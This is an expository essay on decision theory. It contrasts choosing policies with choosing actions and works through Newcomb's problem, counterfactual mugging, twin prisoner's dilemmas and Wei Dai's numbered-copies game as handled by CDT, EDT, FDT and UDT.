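# Choosing policies rather than actions: policy-level decision procedures in multi-agent dilemmas

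## Actions, policies and the standpoint of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, whether a person or a program. In the usual procedure, the agent starts from the moment of choice. It lists the actions open to it, works out how well each would turn out given everything it has learned, and takes the best. In a less familiar procedure, the agent lists policies, which are complete plans that fix an action for each thing it might learn. It picks the best policy and then performs the action that policy assigns to what it has in fact learned.

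Choosing a policy and choosing an action usually lead to the same decision. The exceptions tend to involve other agents, such as copies of one program that share a task, or a blackmailer who predicts how the victim will respond. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory (FDT) that tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The paper's equations rank actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that they prefer a version in which agents "iterate over policies (mappings from observations to actions) rather than actions", and that this matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas. The paper does not include any of those dilemmas.

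### A lamp and two buttons

An agent sits in front of a lamp that will light up red or green, and it can press one of two buttons. On red, the left button is worth 10 to the agent and the right button 4. On green, left is worth 2 and right 6. The colour is the agent's *observation*, meaning whatever it has learned by the time it acts, and the press is its *action*. A *policy* assigns a button to each colour. Two buttons for each of two colours make 2 × 2 = 4 policies: always left, always right, left on red with right on green, and right on red with left on green. (The number grows fast: two buttons and ten colours make 1,024.)

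The payoffs are utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure them with lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under orthodox theory, the agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility, and nearly all the theories that compete over the cases here keep that rule.

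Before the lamp lights, the agent gives each colour a probability of one half. These probabilities, held before the observation, are its *prior*. When the agent sees red, it *updates* by ruling out the possibilities in which the lamp is green and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, so that red now has probability 1.

Scored by the prior, left on red with right on green is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Always left is worth 6, always right 5, and the remaining policy 3. Scored after updating, left beats right on red by 10 to 4, and right beats left on green by 6 to 2. So the best policy and the best updated actions agree, and different payoffs would not have changed that. Write π for a policy, x for an observation and π(x) for the action the policy assigns to it. Then

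EU(π) = the sum, over all observations x, of P(x) × EU(π(x), given x)

and each term contains only the action for that one observation. An agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term on its own, and multiplying a term by the fixed number P(x) does not change which action is best in it. (There is one loose end. An observation with prior probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so the best policy may assign anything at all to it.)

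An agent that chooses from the prior can still use evidence. Wei Dai (2009) illustrates this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program must output the probability that the next ball is red. Without ever updating, it looks for the rule from past draws to predictions that earns the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same probabilities.

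### When something responds to what the agent would do

In a variant of this case, a forecaster correctly predicts, before the lamp lights, which button the agent would press on red. If the agent would press "right" on red, the forecaster adds 20 to whatever the agent earns on green. There is no bonus on red.

| Policy | Lamp alone | Lamp with forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Left on red, left on green | 6 | 6 |
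| Left on red, right on green | 8 | 8 |
| Right on red, left on green | 3 | 13 |
| Right on red, right on green | 5 | 15 |

Always pressing right is now the best policy by a wide margin. But an agent that sees red and updates on it still compares 10 with 4 and presses left, because the bonus comes only on green. The terms in the formula are no longer separate, since the term for green now depends on the action that the policy assigns to red.

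The best-known case of this kind is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, the usual name in this literature for a near-perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the prediction is perfect, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing has a value of $100. But once the agent has seen heads and updated on it, paying only loses it $100.

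Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent which selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, by selecting the matching policy, while the reverse is sometimes impossible. The policy selector therefore does better whenever the two differ. This is correct if "better" means higher expected utility under the prior, but a critic will dispute that standard. An agent looking at a red lamp knows that green is not coming, so the critic will ask why it should give up 6 units for a bonus it knows it will not get.

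Meacham (2010) answers a complaint of this kind in *Binding and Its Consequences*, which sketches *cohesive decision theory*. Under this theory, an agent should perform the act prescribed by the complete strategy with the highest expected utility by the agent's initial probabilities. Critics had objected that an agent ought to do what looks reasonable by its current probabilities. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the objection assumes its conclusion, and that a decision rule must be judged by its verdicts on cases. This reply answers the charge that the rule is confused, but it is less effective against the red-lamp case, because the feeling that one should press left there is itself a verdict on a case.

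People respond to one another's policies all the time, so none of this depends on forecasters with special powers. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an everyday example in which Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose both get 0 if Bob leaves her alone. If he steals and she lets it go, he gains 1 and she loses 1. If he steals and she retaliates, he loses 5 and she loses 3. "Never steal" and "retaliate if robbed" then form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Bob would lose by stealing, and Alice would gain nothing by dropping her policy, since nobody is robbing her. Standard game theory nonetheless rules this equilibrium out. It requires subgame perfection, meaning that each part of a plan must be worth carrying out when its turn comes, and Alice, once robbed, would only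 hurt herself further by retaliating. UDT drops this requirement. If Bob would certainly steal from Alice if her policy were to let it go, but would steal only with probability p if her policy were to retaliate, she loses 1 under the first policy and 3p on average under the second. Retaliation is therefore the better policy for her whenever p is below one third.

### Three choices in designing a procedure

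The example of the lamp with the forecaster combines three choices that a designer can make separately, so not all of this is due to "choosing policies".

A decision procedure can rank single actions or whole policies. Its standpoint is the set of probabilities it uses to score them, which can be the prior or the updated ones. A procedure that scores by the prior is *updateless*, even if it ranks only single actions. A procedure also uses a *hypothetical*, Yudkowsky and Soares's term for the picture of the world an agent forms when it asks what would be true if it chose a given option.

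Newcomb's problem illustrates how the kinds of hypothetical differ. The standpoint of choice makes no difference here, because the agent observes nothing useful before choosing. The agent may take either box B alone or both boxes, A and B. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) values each option by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. If it learned that it had taken only box B, it would expect the box to be full with probability 0.99, which makes the option worth $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both, it would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore takes one box. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) compares options by varying only the action and what it physically causes. The prediction has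 already been made, so box B has the same chance of being full either way. CDT therefore takes both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more whatever that chance is.

A *logical* hypothetical changes the output of the agent's decision function and everything that depends on it, including the forecast of anyone who has worked out that output. FDT uses this kind and, like EDT, calculates $990,000 against $11,000. This involves no signal to the past. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that imagining the action changing while the function's output stays the same is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

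Logical and evidential dependence differ in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion both disposes people to smoke and kills them, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an agent following EDT in its simplest form abstains. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already knew its own inclinations would learn nothing further from the act.) But the lesion does not depend on anybody's decision function, so FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking. Determining which facts do depend on a function's output is difficult, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Their equation takes the pattern of dependence as given, and in a thought experiment the description of the case usually supplies it.

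With the three choices apart, one can ask which of them made the agent press right on red.

- Suppose the agent ranks whole policies from the prior but uses a causal hypothetical, and the forecaster has already finished. Let q be the chance that the bonus is in place. Left on red with right on green is then worth 8 + 10q, and always right is worth 5 + 10q. The agent presses left.
- Suppose it ranks whole policies with a logical hypothetical but scores them by updated beliefs. On red, every policy that says "left" scores 10 and every policy that says "right" scores 4. Left again.
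- Suppose it ranks single actions, from the prior, with a logical hypothetical. Switching from left to right on red costs ½ × 6 = 3 and brings in ½ × 20 = 10, whatever the agent does on green. It presses right.

In this example, then, the prior and the logical hypothetical fully account for the result, and choosing whole policies adds nothing. LessWrong describes a matching pattern in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega has already scanned the agent, but nobody has seen the coin yet. A CDT agent offered the chance to commit to paying at that point has no observation to update on, but it still refuses because it believes it can't influence the scan. An EDT agent accepts if it thinks its choice is correlated with the scanned copy's.

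Ranking policies rather than single actions matters in its own right when the value of an action at one observation depends on the action taken at another, for example if the forecaster paid only for a certain combination of buttons. An agent that ranks single actions then has to guess what it does on the other colour, and may guess badly. Dai found this fault in the original theory, now called UDT1, and fixed it in UDT1.1. According to *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the revised algorithm scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, then only looks up the answer.

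*Timeless decision theory* (TDT) was conceived before either version of UDT, though it was not published first. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represents a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which gives TDT a logical hypothetical. But a TDT agent updates on its observations before it scores its options, according to LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory*, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

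FDT is hard to classify because its published equation is updateless, but LessWrong describes the paper as a general framework that stays neutral on updating. In the equation, an observation does not rule out any possibilities. It only determines which output the agent imagines changing, such as the output given red rather than the output given green. This explains why an FDT agent takes only box B in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, even when it can see the million. The equation seems the better guide to what an FDT agent would do.

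| Theory | Object ranked | Standpoint | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Action | Updated beliefs | Causal |
| EDT | Action | Updated beliefs | Evidential |
| TDT | Action | Updated beliefs | Logical, built on causal graphs |
| UDT1 | Action | Prior | Logical, closer in spirit to EDT |
| UDT1.1 | Policy | Prior | Logical, closer in spirit to EDT |
| FDT | Action in the published equation, policy in the preferred version | Prior in the published equation | Logical, built on causal graphs |
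| Cohesive decision theory | Policy | Prior | Causal or evidential |

The last row shows that the choices are independent. Meacham ranks whole strategies using the initial probabilities and offers causal and evidential versions, neither of which refers to the outputs of computations. Soares and Fallenstein credit the idea of varying the algorithm's output to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, and treat it as a separate insight from policy selection.

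### Keeping a plan and working one out

Updateless choice differs from what philosophers call *resolute choice*, which is making a plan and sticking to it, though the two can look alike. The difference matters when predictors are involved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways to handle a sequence of decisions, and the lamp example can illustrate them if the agent has time to think before the forecaster makes its prediction. A naive agent chooses "always right", but changes its mind when it sees red and presses left. The forecaster predicted this, so the agent gets no bonus. A sophisticated agent predicts its own change of mind and looks for a way to prevent it. It would give up as much as 7 units, the difference between 15 and 8, to have the left button jammed in advance. A resolute agent adopts "always right" and presses right on red because that was its plan.

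The encyclopedia entry raises a doubt about resolute choice. If the agent on red prefers left, all things considered, it is unclear what it could mean for the agent to choose right. If keeping its word matters to the agent, that should already show up in the utilities. An updateless agent does not face the puzzle in this form, because it acts on the ranking by the prior and so does not prefer one button while pressing the other. It also doesn't need a plan made earlier. Meacham stresses this about cohesive decision theory, which requires no willpower, foresight or past commitment. Suppose the forecaster finished its work before the agent existed, and the agent first considers the matter with the red light already on. A resolute agent then has no plan to keep, but an updateless agent with a logical hypothetical works out what the best policy would have been and presses right.

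The idea of judging an act by the plan it belongs to is older than any of the theories built around computation. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in 1990. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for deciding by overall policy, and Soares and Fallenstein name him as a forerunner of UDT. These proposals differ from Meacham's cohesive decision theory both in how they work and in what they require. In one puzzle, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many ever-smaller pieces, and God expels her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each further piece is worth taking on its own, so an Eve who decides piece by piece takes them all and is expelled. Gauthier's and McClennen's approaches require her to stop where she planned to, if she made such a plan, while cohesive decision theory only permits her to stop.

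Ranking whole policies also has a drawback, which Meacham concedes. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the local bar if she stayed sober, but expects that she would drink if she went. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. This assumes that the agent will carry out every part of the policy it selects, which may be a safe assumption for a program but is a poor one for someone who expects to drink.

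## The prisoner's dilemma between identical copies

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that the players are copies, two runs of one deterministic program with the same prior and the same observation, and that each of them knows this. Each cares only about its own payoff. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, shown for the copy that chooses the row:

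| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each copy gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Defecting guarantees the 1, while the 2 depends on the other copy's choice, which the first can't physically influence. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the 1 in box A and the 2 in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* credits the philosopher David Lewis with showing this in 1979.

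### How each theory scores the choice

A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it defects. It uses the same p in both calculations because its act has no physical effect on the other copy, so defecting is better by 1 for any p. The other copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

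Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy, because cooperating yields 1 less than defecting no matter what the other agent does. Soares and Fallenstein cite Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and James Joyce for this view.

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would conclude that the copy had cooperated too, and would expect a payoff of 2. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect a payoff of 1.

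That result depends on what the agent already believes about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take $1 or $100, with a minute chance that a cosmic ray flips its choice and leaves it with a $1,000 hospital bill. If the agent almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray, and an EDT agent takes the $1. The same thing can happen between copies. Suppose a copy is nearly sure that it defects, and believes it would cooperate only if a stray particle upset its own machine. Cooperating would then be evidence of a fault on its side alone, with the other copy still defecting, and would score 0 against 1. Both copies defect, and the belief they started from turns out to be true. (If a copy gives cooperation a probability of exactly zero, it can't score it at all, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.)

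The FDT agent also cooperates, but its calculation resembles CDT's more than EDT's. The two formulas are:

CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x its observation (OBS), V the utility it ends up with, and E the expected value. G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The *do* operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to ACT, the physical action, while an FDT agent applies it to a variable representing the output of its decision function.

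Between copies, that output variable has an arrow to each player's action. The agent calculates that setting it to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. It therefore returns "cooperate". The payoffs 3 and 0 don't enter the calculation because no setting of the variable produces them.

The formula can refer to itself without being circular because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value, just as one can write down a sum before working it out.

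A CDT agent will object that defection *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance. Saying that defection is better in each column assumes that the agent's choice can change while the other player's stays fixed. An FDT agent denies this when the other player is a copy. Their answer seems right, so the dominance argument gives no independent support to CDT. But their answer doesn't refute CDT either. Both sides agree that two cooperators end up richer than two defectors, and a CDT agent will say that each cooperator gets its 2 because of the other's choice, which it did nothing to cause.

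### What an observation changes

CDT's formula conditions on the observation x, while FDT's formula uses x only in the name of the variable. An FDT agent that sees y instead therefore keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on FDT(P, G, y).

The calculation for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows this at work. The predictor, again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing that B is full. The graph contains one output for "full" and another for "empty", and the prediction determines which of them controls the agent's action. Assume the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. When it sees a full box, it works out what would follow from each output for "full":

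- If the output is "take only B", box B is full with probability 0.99. The agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- If the output is "take both", box B is full with probability 0.01. The agent expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It therefore leaves box A behind. In the second calculation it mostly considers situations in which it would be looking at an empty box.

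With copies that always see the same thing, none of this affects the choice. If both sit in red rooms or both in green rooms, the value of a policy is a sum with a separate term for each colour, as it was for the lamp alone, and the agent will cooperate on both. Ranking policies adds nothing to ranking actions here. (That changes when the copies can have different observations, because the value of one output may then depend on another.)

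### Binding before the copying

Ranking policies is not enough to make a CDT agent cooperate, even though a policy-level procedure is often described as doing what one would have committed to in advance. A timeline from Soares and Fallenstein helps to explain why. At time 1, a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite its own decision procedure. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each copy has another chance to rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma.

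At time 1 there is only one program, and both future players will be copies of it. Rewriting it to cooperate would therefore make both players cooperate, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, a rewrite at time 3 changes only one machine, so the agent expects to lose 1 and gain nothing, and it stays as it is. Its preferences are the same at both times, but its choice affects fewer players at time 3.

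A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time 1 does not become an FDT agent. By CDT's standard, the best successor is a program that does whatever would have been best according to causal hypotheticals drawn up at time 1. This program does well in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite, but it does as badly as before in problems that began earlier, such as one against a copy made before the rewrite.

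Some causal decision theorists accept all this. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and Joyce as holding that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance to an act that would be irrational when the time came. That position is consistent, because a rewrite at time 1 has different physical effects from a rewrite at time 3. A programmer who could alter only one of the two copies before the game should make it defect, as Soares and Fallenstein agree, but a programmer writing the code for both should make them cooperate. The dispute is over which of these programmers a copy resembles when it deliberates. The forum post *operationalizing fdt* calls the appeal to commitments unsatisfying because a commitment is not the true reason to cooperate, and says it makes no sense to defect merely because one failed to commit earlier. Many people share this intuition, but it is not an argument that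 a CDT agent has to accept.

A CDT agent that ranks whole policies after the copying is in the same position as the agent at time 3. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this precise using graphs with two layers. One layer holds ordinary variables such as choices and payoffs, and the other holds the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a choice is the agent's decision rule, which in these one-decision problems amounts to its policy.

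The twin dilemma can be drawn as a physical graph or a logical graph. In the physical graph, the shared source code has an arrow to each player's policy. Changing one's own policy means changing how the code compiled on one machine, which doesn't affect the other player. In the logical graph, changing one's policy means changing how the code compiles on every machine, so the twin's policy depends on one's own. An agent defects if it chooses its policy using the physical graph and cooperates if it uses the logical graph.

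MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories by their type of hypothetical and by whether they are updateless, and report what each recommends:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
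| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Going updateless never changes the answer for the twins, although it always does for transparent boxes. MacDermott and colleagues note that it also makes no difference in a twin version of any game in which each player makes one choice with nothing to observe.

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas an agent ranking policies causally ignored the forecaster in the lamp example. The two cases differ in timing. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's policy to the predictor's way of predicting, as if the predictor read the policy after the agent had set it. The lamp's forecaster had finished its forecast before the agent chose anything. If the policy and the prediction in Newcomb's problem both came from an earlier common source, the graph would look like the physical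 graph of the twins, and updateless CDT would take both boxes.

### When the other player is only similar

Exact copies are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the other player's choice matches the agent's with probability r, whichever option the agent takes. If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability r, so cooperation has an expected payoff of 2r. If the agent defects, the other defects with probability r and cooperates with probability 1 − r, so defection has an expected payoff of r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. Cooperation is better when 2r > 3 − 2r, or r > 3/4. At r = 0.9, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperation and 1.2 for defection. At r = 0.7, it is 1.4 for cooperation and 1.6 for defection.

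The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

The match must hold whichever option the agent takes. Suppose two unrelated players each defect 95% of the time. Their choices match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), well above 3/4. But the other player cooperates with probability 0.05 whatever the agent does, so defecting still wins by 1. A long record of agreement is therefore not, by itself, a reason to cooperate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher when the agent cooperates than when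 it defects.

Theories differ over what "if" means here. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes this as a disagreement about which non-causal correlations matter. Under CDT none do, under EDT all do, and under FDT only those that would be different if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to distinguish the last two. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. But if both are working out the same sum, their displays depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Occasional malfunctions in one of them weaken this dependence but don't remove it.

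Two agents' choices can be logically dependent even if they don't always match. Soares and Fallenstein describe a clear example, an opponent that randomly does what the agent's algorithm does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The algorithm is still an input to the opponent's choice. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, goes further and applies the same treatment to two agents whose decision functions are merely similar. If their decisions are 80% correlated, Topper has the FDT agent evaluate cooperation by setting its own output to "cooperate" and assigning an 80% probability to the other agent cooperating. With Topper's payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, cooperating is worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2.

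The forum post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* disputes that step. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents with different hardware or shortcuts will approximate it differently, so they compute different functions. In the graph, the ideal theory has an arrow to each approximation, and each approximation has an arrow to one player's action. An agent that intervenes on its own approximation therefore changes only its own action, even though the two actions are correlated through their common source. In this model, a graph-based FDT agent defects, for much the same reason that a CDT agent defects against an exact copy. An updateless agent that conditions on its output accounts for the correlation and cooperates, provided the two approximations are similar enough.

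One reply is that the two agents might be running exactly the same approximation. Let s be the probability that they are, and suppose their choices have no logical link otherwise. By cooperating, an agent gives up 1 and raises the other's chance of cooperating by s, which is worth 2s to it, so cooperating is worthwhile only if s is above one half. According to the post, s would probably be far lower, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link.

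A commenter on the post gave a better reply, arguing that it takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. People add such variables to a model because they help predict what follows from a decision, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. An agent could then use one variable for "what programs like this do in dilemmas like this", with some noise on each arrow, which would bring back Topper's calculation. But the verdict would then depend on how coarse the agent makes its variables, and FDT has no rule for choosing this. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares let their FDT agent cooperate with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm, and they acknowledge that a full statement of the theory needs a notion of similarity between algorithms.

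### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no accepted method for deriving logical dependence from evidence. The trouble with similar players is one symptom of this open problem. MacDermott and colleagues compare how one could learn what is needed to apply each theory. For EDT, one could watch similar agents face the problem and record their actions and outcomes. For CDT, one could assign actions to such agents at random, as in a clinical trial. There is no corresponding experiment for FDT, because nobody can make every instance of a program compile differently and observe the result. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem" because they cannot say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

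Recognising even exact copies is difficult. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would tell that its opponent runs the same algorithm if the opponent's code were in another programming language or deliberately obscured. A description of the world in terms of molecules doesn't identify the algorithms running in it.

Evaluating defection also raises a conceptual difficulty. If a deterministic program cooperates on a given input, it is logically impossible for it to defect on that input, so an agent that evaluates defection has to work out what would be true if something logically impossible were true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that one would need to specify how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow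 if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. And an agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The analogy with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician who reasons this way usually doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that understands FDT may already know that it will cooperate and still has to say what would follow if it didn't.

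Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of updateless decision theory that doesn't use a graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one searches for a proof, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that some policy would lead to it. Between copies, the search finds no proof that either option yields 3, because both players run the same code, but it finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so the agent cooperates. This method recovers the right dependence from the code alone, but it requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, and it has trouble wherever chance is involved. It can also misjudge other programs. If a program always picks the worst of three options, one can prove that it doesn't pick the middle one. Because anything follows from a contradiction, one can then also prove that picking the middle option would bring the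 best outcome.

The later *operationalizing fdt* tries to derive the graph from probabilities. Statisticians can often infer the direction of causation from which variables become independent once they hold others fixed, and the author proposes the same test for logical facts. The test works only for facts the agent doesn't yet know, so the agent must first forget the relevant ones or return to an earlier state of belief. One option is to use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The agent could restore the inductor to an earlier state. The author concedes that one step of the procedure still relies on intuition.

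Wei Dai doubts that the theory needs a graph. He prefers to treat "this program outputs cooperate" as a logical statement that the agent is uncertain about, and to condition on it in the ordinary way. He finds this simpler and knows of no compelling argument for the graph-based approach, though he supports research on it and grants that his own approach has unresolved problems. One of them, which EDT shares, is that once the agent is certain what its program outputs, conditioning on any other output is undefined. FDT's published formula uses a graph partly for this reason, but Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope for a version based on conditioning.

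Like Dai, MacDermott and colleagues lean toward updateless EDT for practical purposes. They suggest that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it requires only ordinary correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined, such as the smoking lesion. The dilemma against an opponent who is similar but not identical looks like an exception, because it is well defined and, if *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* uses the right graph, the two theories differ on it. Against an exact copy, both theories assign a value of 2 to cooperating and 1 to defecting, as long as the agent has not yet ruled out either choice.

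## Two copies that must give different answers

In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies saw the same thing, so one output of their program determined what both did. Wei Dai devised a game in which they see different things. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and answers A or B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want the same outcome, so neither has a reason to cheat.

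A policy assigns an answer to each number, and there are four of them:

| Answer on 1 | Answer on 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
| B | B | 0 |

Anyone writing the program for both copies would easily see what to do. The game interested Dai because his own theory, UDT, apparently failed to find this solution. He had often described UDT as finding the best overall strategy and following it, but the algorithm he had written down compared only the possible outputs for the one input it had received. He had assumed that this would still produce the best strategy, since the algorithm accounts for the logical links between different runs of itself, but the game seemed to be a counterexample.

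### What copy 1 can work out by itself

Suppose copy 1 believes that copy 2 will answer A with probability q, whatever copy 1 does. Then the expected payoff is 10(1 − q) for answering A and 10q for answering B. Nothing in the game favours either letter, so the natural value of q is one half, and both answers have an expected payoff of 5. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing. If each copy tosses its own coin, they differ half the time and get 5 on average.

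Other values of q don't help if both copies hold them. Suppose the program believes that programs like itself tend to answer A, so it sets q at 0.8. Copy 1 compares an expected payoff of 2 for A with 8 for B, and answers B. Copy 2 believes the same about copy 1, so it also answers B. The copies succeed only if one thinks its partner is more likely to answer A and the other thinks its partner is more likely to answer B.

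Logical dependence rescued the copies in the prisoner's dilemma, so it is worth trying here. Let m be the probability that the two answers match, whichever answer copy 1 gives. Then A scores 10(1 − m), and so does B. The two answers tie for every value of m, however strong the link is and whichever way it runs. Dai considered the two extremes:

- If the outputs must be equal, both answers score 0. The copies expect to fail and they do.
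- If the outputs must be opposite, both answers score 10. Copy 1 might as well answer A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also answers A, so both get 0 after expecting 10.

The link is missing because the copies have different inputs. If the program computes a function S, two copies with the same observation x both output S(x). Numbered copies output S(1) and S(2), which can be any pair of values. Both copies could be running a program that answers A to every number, or one that answers A to odd numbers and B to even ones. Knowing that copy 2 runs the same code therefore doesn't tell copy 1 whether S(2) equals S(1). Copy 1 would have to know what the code does with each number, which is what it is trying to decide.

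FDT's published formula has the same gap, since it too varies one output at a time. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post with a long discussion beneath it, Vladimir Slepnev finds it mystifying that FDT went back to ranking actions when Dai had already published a repair. (FDT's preferred, policy-ranking version would not have the gap.)

### The two formulas

McAllister's note presents both the original algorithm and the repaired one. Both represent the world as a list of programs, some of which may run the agent as a subroutine. Each program has a set of possible *execution histories*, which are complete records of what it might do. E is a combination of histories, one for each program, and U(E) is the utility the agent assigns to it. Y is an output of the agent and X is an input, which Dai takes to include the agent's whole memory as well as what it currently perceives.

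UDT1 scores each output Y for the input X that it has received:

EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

It returns the Y with the highest score. Dai calls M a *mathematical intuition*. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The formalism requires these probabilities to add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y, but doesn't specify where they come from. McAllister adds that M doesn't need access to the source code of the world programs, although Dai seems to assume that it has it.

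UDT1.1 scores complete mappings f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

It returns f*(X), where f* is the best mapping. An agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation.

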